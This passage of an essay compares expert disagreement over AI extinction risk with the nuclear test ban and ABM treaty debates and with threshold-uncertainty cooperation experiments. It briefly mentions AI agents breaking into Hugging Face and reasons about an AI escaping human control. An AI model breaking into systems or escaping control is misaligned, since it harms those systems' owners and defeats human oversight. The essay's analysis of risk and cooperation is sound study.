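Selection and self-interest also contribute to the disagreement. Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the concerned participants, and the careers of people who work on AI safety depend on the danger being real. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed possible differences in personality, since the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. In the larger 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views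 when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

But the two superpowers agreed about blast despite their interests. If a laboratory had misstated the reach of a bomb, the next test would have shown the error. Interests have more influence where no such test exists, as they may in the dispute over nuclear winter.

The remaining explanation is ignorance about an event with no precedent. Participants on both sides of the collaboration admitted to it, and several called their own long-range forecasts unreliable. But ignorance alone should make people unsure, rather than sure of opposite things. More likely, the lack of evidence leaves each person's starting assumptions almost unchanged, and colleagues who share those assumptions reinforce them. The field may mature without converging if what it learns about AI systems doesn't bear on the assumptions that divide it.

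### The case for a normal technology

The best-known recent statement of the sceptics' case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while remaining under human control. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still build products from it, and people and institutions must change how they work, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that a system can be brilliant at solving problems but have little power if people limit what it can do.

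The sceptics in the collaboration made similar arguments. They thought self-driving cars had shown that the last few difficult tasks can take a long time, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely. They saw no reason an AI would want to harm people, since most possible goals don't require it, and deception and violence are inefficient ways to achieve anything.

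The sceptics' main argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If it takes five separate failures, each with a 25% chance, the chance of all five is about 0.1% (0.25⁵), which was also the sceptics' initial median estimate. The concerned group answered that survival also requires many things to go right. If five safeguards must all hold and each has a 90% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Both calculations are correct, but the groups disagree over whether one failure would be enough and whether the failures are independent. An AI able to escape human control might also be able to manage the remaining steps, and multiplying the probabilities would then understate the risk.

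Events since 2025 support part of the normal-technology view. AI has improved very quickly, but Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Slow adoption is less reassuring about other dangers, because AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

### What the track records show

If one side had predicted AI much better so far, there would be some reason to trust it about the future. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Mathematics was the greatest surprise.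 In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The 2022 tournament showed the same pattern. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

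Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for that year were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Some of the most worried forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo described a scenario in which AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence within a single year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%.

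None of this shows who is right about the danger. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The adversarial collaboration offers a more direct test, because its participants said beforehand how particular advances would affect their estimates. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. Yet the sceptics had put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so the result would, if anything, have made them slightly less worried. By their own account, both groups could be badly wrong about mathematics and have almost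 no reason to change their minds about extinction.

Fast progress does weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. Several of them expected little danger before 2100 because they thought AI would take much longer to become powerful, and one said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Sceptics who relied on slow progress should now be more worried, but those who think that a very capable AI would still be a tool, or would have no reason to harm people, have learned much less from a mathematical proof. Most of the collaboration's questions will be answered by 2030, but the organizers left open how far anyone should trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side is right about 2030.

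## Did the nuclear test ban rest on agreed science?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first major agreement to control nuclear arms. In it the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing bombs in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty shows that governments can act together before experts agree about a danger. When the three governments signed it, scientists had been arguing for nine years about how much harm the tests did and for five about whether anyone could catch a country that tested underground, and they had settled neither question.

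### Is there a safe dose?

The public argument began with the Bravo test of March 1954, which contaminated Rongelap. The bomb released about twice the 8 megatons the testers had expected. Its fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died, and radiation certainly played a part, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

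Nobody doubted that doses on that scale were dangerous, but there was dispute about the far smaller doses that reached everyone else. Hydrogen bombs throw debris into the stratosphere, and it falls all over the globe, sometimes for years. Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere.

If harm is proportional to dose, halving the dose halves the number of people who fall ill, but no dose is entirely safe. If there is a threshold, a dose below it harms nobody. Many poisons have a threshold. The body can process a small amount of alcohol without harm, for example. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) assumed that radiation had one too, and that the dose from fallout was below it. The AEC was responsible both for developing nuclear weapons and for protecting the public from radiation. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the radiation from the tests was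 "far below the levels which could be harmful".

Geneticists had reason to doubt this. In 1927 Hermann Muller had discovered that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and later experiments found the same relationship down to 25 rads. If a cancer starts with a mutation in a single body cell, the number of cancers might also rise in proportion to the dose.

Edward Lewis, who studied fruit flies at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), looked for that line in people. His work is the subject of Caron's *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (2003). He collected figures on leukaemia in four groups: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, adults who had received radiation treatment for a disease of the spine, infants whom doctors had irradiated to shrink an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. He then compared the number of cases with the estimated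 doses. In May 1957 he published his result in the journal *Science*. Each rad of accumulated dose seemed to cause about two extra cases of leukaemia a year in every million people:

Extra cases per year = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × dose in rads × number of people

This was a great improvement on extrapolating from flies, but the number was fairly uncertain. Eighteen months earlier, Lewis had made a rough estimate about ten times higher, using the survivors nearest the explosions. Most of his data came from people who had received large doses. He had only one small set of figures below 100 rads, and a threshold in that range could have gone undetected. Lewis admitted this to Congress, but said that without other information "the only prudent course" was to assume that the line continued downwards. George Beadle, who ran the biology division at Caltech, wrote that the data fitted both a straight line and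 a threshold at low doses.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard from both sides in May and June 1957. The experts on each side were qualified and were looking at the same few sets of patients. Jacob Furth, president of the American Association for Cancer Research, had studied leukaemia for almost 30 years. In a written statement he called it "mere speculation" that every dose, however small, causes cancer. Shields Warren, a former head of biology and medicine at the AEC, objected that Lewis's low-dose results were not statistically significant. Lewis replied that they were, at the 2% level. Under questioning, Warren conceded that the official safe limit for strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout that collects in bone, was also "an educated guess". Hardin Jones of the University of California thought that Lewis might have underestimated the danger.

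### One risk, counted two ways

The committee asked Lewis how many Americans fallout would kill through leukaemia. He assumed that it gave each person about 0.001 rads a year. A simplified calculation reproduces his answer. After 30 years a person would have received 0.03 rads, which the formula converts to a yearly risk of 0.06 in a million, or about 1 in 17 million. Hardly anyone would change their plans to avoid a risk that small, but among the roughly 170 million people in the United States it means about 10 deaths a year. If all of the world's 2.8 billion people had received the same dose, about 170 would have died each year.

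Lewis told the committee that testing at the 1957 rate would cause 10 deaths a year, and that the current toll was only 1 to 3 because fallout had not yet built up. He called this "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, but added that it did "correspond to somebody".

Defenders of testing usually quoted the risk to an individual. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, did so in April 1957 in an open letter to Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel peace laureate, who had just appealed for an end to the tests. Libby pointed out that people who live a mile above sea level receive twice as much cosmic radiation as people on the coast, and that moving from a wooden house to certain brick ones adds far more radiation than fallout does. He wrote that no scientist claimed there was no risk, and weighed a "small controlled risk" from testing against the "terrible risk" of giving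 up the country's defences.

Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, preferred to multiply the risk by the number of people exposed. Using a draft of Lewis's paper, he estimated that one more British hydrogen bomb, with five megatons of its energy from fission, would kill 1,000 people through leukaemia. Lewis was reluctant to extend his estimate to the rest of the world. But Pauling and Libby could both have accepted Lewis's figure without changing their minds about testing. Pauling objected to imposing any deaths on people who had not agreed to the risk, while Libby thought testing was worth a few deaths.

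Other claims are harder to reconcile. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, Libby also said fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. On Lewis's straight line, that increase would raise deaths from 10 Americans a year to 150,000. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote with Albert Latter that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being "one ounce overweight". They thought small doses might even do some good.

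Teller and Pauling debated on live television in San Francisco on 20 February 1958. Pauling said that testing at the current rate would cause harmful genetic mutations in 15,000 children a year. Teller answered that the damage had "not been proved" by decent statistics and might or might not exist.

Teller was right that statistics had not proved the damage, but they could hardly have done so even if Lewis was correct. Suppose a country has 10,000 leukaemia deaths in an average year. Chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so nobody could detect 10 extra deaths caused by fallout. A test explosion could settle an argument about blast, but here another one would only have added a little more radiation that nobody could trace to particular deaths.

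Where the science was unsettled, the two men argued from their politics. Teller, a Jewish Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, told viewers that he was passionately opposed to killing but even fonder of freedom, while Pauling was a pacifist. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate* notes that science was secondary by the end. Beadle saw the same tendency in scientists generally. He wrote that those who believed nuclear weapons prevented war tended to dismiss the hazards of testing, and those who feared an arms race were tempted to use arguments that "sound scientific but are not".

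Pauling's petition against nuclear testing eventually collected 11,021 signatures from 49 countries, and he believed it represented the views of most of the world's scientists. But the historian Robert Divine found that most leading scientists in the United States had not signed. Like the 2023 statement on AI risk, the petition showed that a coalition existed but was poor evidence of a consensus.

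Later research has supported Pauling more than Teller. In a 2001 study, two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. That figure covers many kinds of cancer over people's lifetimes, so it isn't directly comparable with Lewis's 10 leukaemia deaths a year. But Burr and Montford noted in 2003 that scientists were still debating the effects of low doses, 40 years after the treaty.

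### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Governments also needed to know whether they could detect violations of a ban. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. President Eisenhower, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to ask scientists whether a ban could be monitored.

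Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva that summer. A bomb exploded in the air can be detected by its radioactive debris, sound waves and burst of radio energy. An underground bomb may release none of these, but it shakes the ground, and distant instruments can record the tremor. Earthquakes also shake the ground, so a recorded tremor may not have come from a bomb.

The Geneva experts disagreed about how easily underground explosions could be told apart from earthquakes, but they produced a joint report. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Encouraged by the report, Eisenhower announced the next day, 22 August, that the United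 States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

The agreement among the scientists lasted about four months. Later in 1958, the United States carried out a series of underground tests, Hardtack II, and the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests studied the tremors. In December it reported that earthquakes of the relevant size were more common and harder to distinguish from bombs than the Geneva experts had thought, so inspectors would have to make many more visits. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions and accused the Americans of creating a diversion.

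The Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, as Soviet scientists had said at the time. Some of the Air Force's own scientists also had doubts, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The Soviets could check the American figures for blast but not this analysis, and their objection had little effect.

Teller raised a different problem, that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The hot gas would spread out before pressing on the rock, so less of the energy would go into shaking the ground. He suggested that this could cut the energy reaching the ground to a third or even a tenth of the usual amount. At a tenth, a 50-kiloton test would look like a 5-kiloton one. Carson Mark, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, disagreed that anyone could muffle a test this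 way. American policymakers were therefore getting contradictory advice from the country's two weapons laboratories.

Much of the later bargaining was about the number of inspections. In the early 1960s the usual American demand was for 20 a year, based on visiting about a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. This implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors choose *n* of them at random, and a visit always exposes a bomb, the chance of catching a country that carries out *t* secret tests is approximately:

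P = 1 − (1 − n/100)^t

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (usual Soviet offer) | 3% | 14% |
| 5 (fewest that Kennedy would consider) | 5% | 23% |
| 8 (bottom of a later American range) | 8% | 34% |
| 20 (earlier American demand) | 20% | 67% |

These estimates are probably too low, since intelligence reports could direct inspectors to the most suspicious places. But better seismology could not determine what chance of being caught is enough to stop a government from cheating. Eisenhower's second secretary of state, Christian Herter, would have accepted an "imperfect" system that deterred most violations, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

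Both governments also had reasons beyond seismology for their views on inspections. Eisenhower liked inspections partly because they would put "qualified observers" inside a closed country. Khrushchev disliked them for the same reason, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He dismissed the Western scientists who favoured inspections as government employees trying to bring in spies. Even if seismologists had agreed completely, he might not have let the inspectors in.

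### A treaty that went round both disputes

The pause in testing ended when the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later, and together they exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The negotiators still could not agree on inspections, so they turned to a proposal the United States had made in various forms since 1959, to ban all tests except those underground. Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963, but the three governments finished the text in July after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow and signed it on 5 August.

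President Kennedy explained the choice on television the day after the talks ended. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he said that the treaty banned only the tests "that we ourselves can police". American instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from outside the Soviet Union, so the treaty required no control posts or inspectors there. He admitted that a country might get away with a test millions of miles out in space, but it could do the same work underground more cheaply, and legally. By permitting underground tests, the negotiators avoided the argument over earthquakes and gave countries less reason to cheat.

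The same choice made the dispute about radiation less important. An underground test that works properly keeps its radioactive debris in the ground, and the treaty allowed such tests only if the debris stayed inside the testing country. Someone who thought harm rose in a straight line from zero dose could expect the ban to save lives. Even someone who believed in a safe threshold, and so expected no medical benefit, would lose little by accepting a ban that still allowed new weapons.

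Kennedy argued for the ban without claiming that scientists had settled the matter. He conceded that the number of children and grandchildren with cancer might seem "statistically small to some" compared with natural hazards. But he said this was "not a statistical issue", because the loss of even one life should concern everyone and because the tests polluted the air of countries that had never consented to them. His argument needed no more than Lewis's figure of 10 deaths, and a much smaller number would also have been enough. It did require some risk of harm, so it would not have persuaded anyone as sure of a safe threshold as the AEC had been in 1954.

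### What the senators heard

The treaty still needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, whose Foreign Relations Committee held long hearings in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) lists three main disputes among senators and witnesses, none of them about fallout: whether the United States should sign such a treaty with a government that wanted to spread communism, whether the Soviets were ahead in some vital kind of weapon, and whether American weapons needed more tests in the atmosphere. Hardly anyone questioned whether the banned tests could be detected. One official testified that a violator who wanted to be reasonably sure of escaping notice could test no more than about one kiloton in the atmosphere.

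The experts were split on the military questions. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty. John Foster, the director of the other weapons laboratory, Livermore, opposed it, as did Teller and Strauss. Teller said there was a good chance the Soviets had gained a "decisive lead" in their recent tests. He warned that they might build a missile defence, break the treaty, carry out 100 or 500 explosions in a week to prove that it worked, and so win the world. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that the United States was ahead in everything but the very largest bombs, and that the ban would prolong its lead. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, said the hard part of missile defence was telling real warheads from decoys, a problem that had little to do with nuclear testing.

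The Federation of American Scientists reported that many senators were perplexed by scientists who contradicted one another. The committee still voted 16 to 1 for the treaty, and the full Senate approved it by 80 to 19 on 24 September.

The government won over the doubters more with promises than with evidence. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had insisted that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States superior. In August they accepted the treaty on four conditions: a full programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere and better equipment for detecting violations. They still thought testing was valuable, but these measures limited the treaty's disadvantages enough for them to accept it. Several witnesses worried that the measures might speed up the arms race.

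### Did fear of nuclear war carry the treaty?

The test ban may still have rested on agreed science, but about war rather than fallout. In the same address, Kennedy said that an all-out nuclear exchange lasting less than an hour could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians. No important figure on either side disputed that a war would be a catastrophe. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two sides close to war nine months earlier, and officials listed fear of nuclear war among the Soviet Union's possible reasons for signing. On this view, leaders could disagree about strontium-90 and still sign because they agreed about the far greater danger of war, whereas AI experts have no comparable agreement.

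This is a serious objection to treating the test ban as a precedent for AI, and leaders probably would have tried less hard without that fear. But people who shared the fear disagreed about what to do about testing. Teller concluded that the United States had to keep testing to deter an attack, while Pauling concluded the opposite. Leaders had also known for years what hydrogen bombs would do to cities without agreeing on a ban, and even after the Cuban crisis they failed to agree on one that covered underground tests. The treaty also did nothing to make a war less destructive. Kennedy said it would not reduce stockpiles or restrict the use of nuclear weapons in wartime.

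Public alarm better explains why the governments chose to stop tests in the atmosphere. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained that the rest of the world seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he wanted to show otherwise. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". Respected scientists thought the tests were killing people and the AEC could not show they were wrong, which was enough to alarm the public without a scientific consensus.

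The leaders also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, a motive that had nothing to do with radiation or seismology. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, and China worried him most. The Soviets worried more about West Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), which draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, gives Germany a central place. In its account, the treaty made it harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, and in return the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. Khrushchev had also decided after the Cuban missile crisis that confrontation had gone as far as it could, and he wanted better relations with the West.

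Germany and China help to explain why the treaty came in 1963 rather than 1959, when much the same proposal had already been made, but they explain its form less well. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a ban that allowed underground tests would stop a determined country, and thought only that it was "worth a try". China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb 14 months later. France also refused, and carried out about 50 tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk suggests a simpler explanation, that the Soviets changed their minds because their scientists had by then shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground.

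Avoiding the dispute over detection let the superpowers stop adding to worldwide fallout, but it also let underground testing become routine and the arms race continue. Better science did not quickly bring a full ban. By the time governments signed a treaty against all tests in 1996, monitors could detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with "high probability", according to Burr and Montford. Republicans in the US Senate still blocked the treaty's ratification.

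### The treaty against missile defences

In 1972, nine years after the test ban, the superpowers signed another agreement on which experts were divided, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The reason for limiting defences came from a theory about how frightened governments behave.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so the attack would be suicidal. But if the attacker had a defence that could shoot down 90 missiles, only 10 would get through, and a reckless leader might accept that. The same defence would be almost useless against a first strike by all 1,000 missiles. Missile defences therefore help the side that shoots first, which makes both sides more nervous in a crisis. They also encourage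 each side to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced how this theory came to shape the treaty. A network of American physicists, economists and strategists developed it in the late 1950s and the 1960s, several of them while advising the White House. They presented it to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings of scientists from both blocs. At the 1964 meeting in Udaipur, India, two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A joint Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. The US government eventually adopted the network's ideas as its basis for negotiation and, according to Adler, Soviet officials came to accept them too.

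Adler described the network as several factions that had joined forces against intellectual rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Paul Nitze, a critic of the network who later helped negotiate the treaty, called an article by two of its members "outrageous". Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defences, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public opposed them. That figure leaves out scientists who did not speak publicly. Those who did were also judging how governments would react to a new weapon, and no test could show whether they were right. The Senate was much more evenly divided and approved money for an American system by a single vote in August 1969.

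It is hard to know how far the Soviets were persuaded. In November 1964, months after the Udaipur meeting, they paraded what looked like a missile defence of their own through Moscow. Adler himself listed other reasons for them to sign. For instance, the Americans were ahead in technology, and the Soviet leaders hoped to save money and wanted the United States to recognize them as equals.

Cameron doubts that the theory can explain either the test ban or the ABM Treaty. President Nixon needed a success to show voters who were tired of the Vietnam War, and Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay for new weapons. Removing the temptation to strike first was probably not his main aim, because he pressed ahead with missiles that carried several warheads each, which made a first strike more practical. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argued that the treaty succeeded because people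 could support it for different reasons. Some saw it as a step towards disarmament, some thought it made a first strike less tempting, and others expected it to leave the United States with a military advantage.

These criticisms weaken Adler's explanation of the leaders' motives for signing more than his explanation of the treaty's content. Nixon's troubles with Congress and Vietnam gave him a reason to want an agreement with Moscow, but few people would have thought of an agreement to limit defences without the network's theory. Nixon privately shared many of the treaty critics' doubts, but when he presented the agreements to Congress in June 1972, he used the network's reasoning and said the agreements would reduce fear by reducing its causes.

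## Do states have to agree on the size of a danger before they can cooperate?

The superpowers signed the test ban without agreeing on what fallout did to people, and they signed the ABM Treaty while experts were still arguing about missile defence. Two treaties are too few to show how often governments can cooperate despite such disagreement. Economists have studied this with games that vary what the players know about a danger and test whether they still cooperate. In the best-known experiments, uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be (impact uncertainty) made almost no difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about how much restraint would prevent it (threshold uncertainty) usually made cooperation collapse.

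### Two kinds of game

In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two states can each spend 3 on a safety measure that is worth 2 to each of them. If both pay, each gains 1 (2 + 2 − 3). If only one pays, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. So neither pays, and both gain nothing. Promising to pay doesn't help, because each state still gains by breaking its promise.

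In a coordination game, the best move depends on what the others do. Suppose the measure still costs each state 3 but works only if both pay, and is then worth 5 to each. A state that pays gains 2 if its neighbour also pays and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it should pay only if it expects its neighbour to. Both paying and neither paying are stable outcomes, since neither state can gain by changing course alone, but both states are better off when both pay. To reach that outcome, each only needs confidence that the other will pay, which a treaty can provide.

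### A catastrophe with a threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argued that the threat of a catastrophe can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. Climate change that worsens gradually is a prisoners' dilemma, because each country gets only a small part of the benefit of its own cuts. But suppose everyone knows the exact level of emissions that triggers disaster, and the countries' agreed cuts are just enough to stay below it. Barrett wrote that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that shirks brings the disaster on itself as well as on everyone else.

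Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, turned this argument into a game played for real money. Ten players represent identical countries, and poker chips represent units of restraint. Each player can buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each player, including the buyer, so a €1 chip costs its buyer a net €0.95. If the group buys fewer chips than a threshold number, every player loses €15.

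Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips. A fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6 (ten cheap ones and five expensive ones) and return €0.75 to the buyer, for a net cost of €5.25. If the other nine players have bought their shares, a player who buys nothing saves €5.25 but loses €15. Buying a share is worthwhile whenever the loss avoided is greater than the net cost, and here it leaves the player €9.75 better off. But if nobody else buys any chips, a single player can't reach 150 alone and should buy none either, which makes this a coordination game.

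Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (1/100). That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer (€15 ÷ 100), far less than the €0.95 an expensive chip costs after the buyer's own share of the returns. To the group, the same chip is worth €2, twice its price, because it provides €1.50 in reduced risk and €0.50 in returns. The ten players would do best as a group to buy all 200 chips, but each would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

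Hiding the threshold turns the game back into a prisoners' dilemma. Each player starts with €31. If all ten players each buy 20 chips, they finish with €30 each, and if nobody buys any, they finish with €16 each. But a player who buys only the ten cheap chips while the others each buy 20 can expect to finish with €38.

A follow-up paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, gives the general condition for restraint to pay:

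X ≥ (c − b) × W

Here X is the loss from a catastrophe, c is the price of an expensive chip, b is what each chip returns to its buyer, and W is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. With a loss of €15 and a net price of €0.95, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide (15 ÷ 0.95). If the range is wider, players acting in their own interest will cross the threshold.

Impact uncertainty has no such effect. If the threshold is known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even the smallest loss is nearly twice a player's fair share of €5.25. Players can therefore disagree about the size of the catastrophe within that range and each still have reason to pay.

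### What the players did

In the 2012 experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in 40 groups of ten. The researchers didn't tell them that the game was about climate. Each player first proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. Everyone saw these figures before buying chips. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerized spinning wheel determined it afterwards.

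| What the players did not know | Average number of chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. With a hidden threshold, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it.

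Hiding the threshold also made players' pledges less reliable. Players who knew the threshold mostly proposed exactly 150 chips, and 98% of them bought at least as many as they had pledged. Players who knew only its range proposed more, 166 on average, but 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged. In a later questionnaire, they described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments named 2°C as the limit for global warming and then pledged cuts too small to meet it.

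The theory made one wrong prediction, that players facing a hidden threshold would buy nothing. About a third did, but slightly more bought exactly ten, the number available at the cheap price. These players were willing to make a small sacrifice for the group but not a large one.

The 2014 paper tested the predicted dividing line of 15.8 chips by varying the width of the range. The table's third column shows what an extra chip is worth to its buyer in reduced risk, compared with its net price of €0.95.

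| Threshold | Width of range | Value of an extra chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance. With a range only ten chips wider, every group failed. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they probably come from the same groups. The new evidence is therefore in the three middle rows. It supports the theory well, though the players were students at one university with a few euros at stake.

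### Warnings that come halfway

These groups made one decision each, and what they knew about the threshold never changed. Governments decide repeatedly, and may learn more about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning partway through would restore cooperation. In the experiment, 240 people from an Australian university played in 40 groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

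Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120, and on average they had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Those that learned nothing more had a 42% chance. Ten groups received a surprise message before the sixth round that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, but their chance was no better, at 38%. Another ten learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132. They paid in much more during the second half and raised their chance to 61%, but with so few groups the improvement was not statistically significant.

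Groups given the narrower warning needed $132, or $22 from each player, to be certain of avoiding disaster. They paid about $124 on average, and only two of the ten reached $132. Players seem to have aimed for the middle of the range, even though that left a 50% chance of disaster.

Wide uncertainty did less damage in the Australian game than in Magdeburg, where groups had almost no chance of success. Hurlstone and colleagues suggested that repeated play makes cooperation easier, but part of the difference comes from where each range began. In Magdeburg, the first 100 chips did not improve a group's chances, while in the Australian game the range began at zero, so every dollar helped. That alone gave a group that paid about $101 out of a possible $240 a 42% chance of success.

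A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), Hurlstone, White and Newell reported a larger online experiment, with 750 people in 150 groups of five. Some groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was around 150. They then contributed much more, but only 28% of the groups given a rough warning and 36% of those given a precise one reached 150 tokens. Among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start, 28% reached 150. The warning came late, so a group that had contributed 50 tokens by the halfway point, half of the 100 it was aiming for, could reach 150 only if every member contributed the maximum in every remaining round.

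Two other results weaken the conclusion that groups cooperate when they know the threshold and fail when they don't. When the threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the players owned, every group that knew the figure reached it, but so did 80% of the groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150. When the threshold was 150 tokens, three quarters of what they owned, only 64% of the groups reached it, even though they knew the exact figure. Knowing precisely where the danger begins may not be enough if restraint requires a large enough sacrifice.

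### How well the game fits AI

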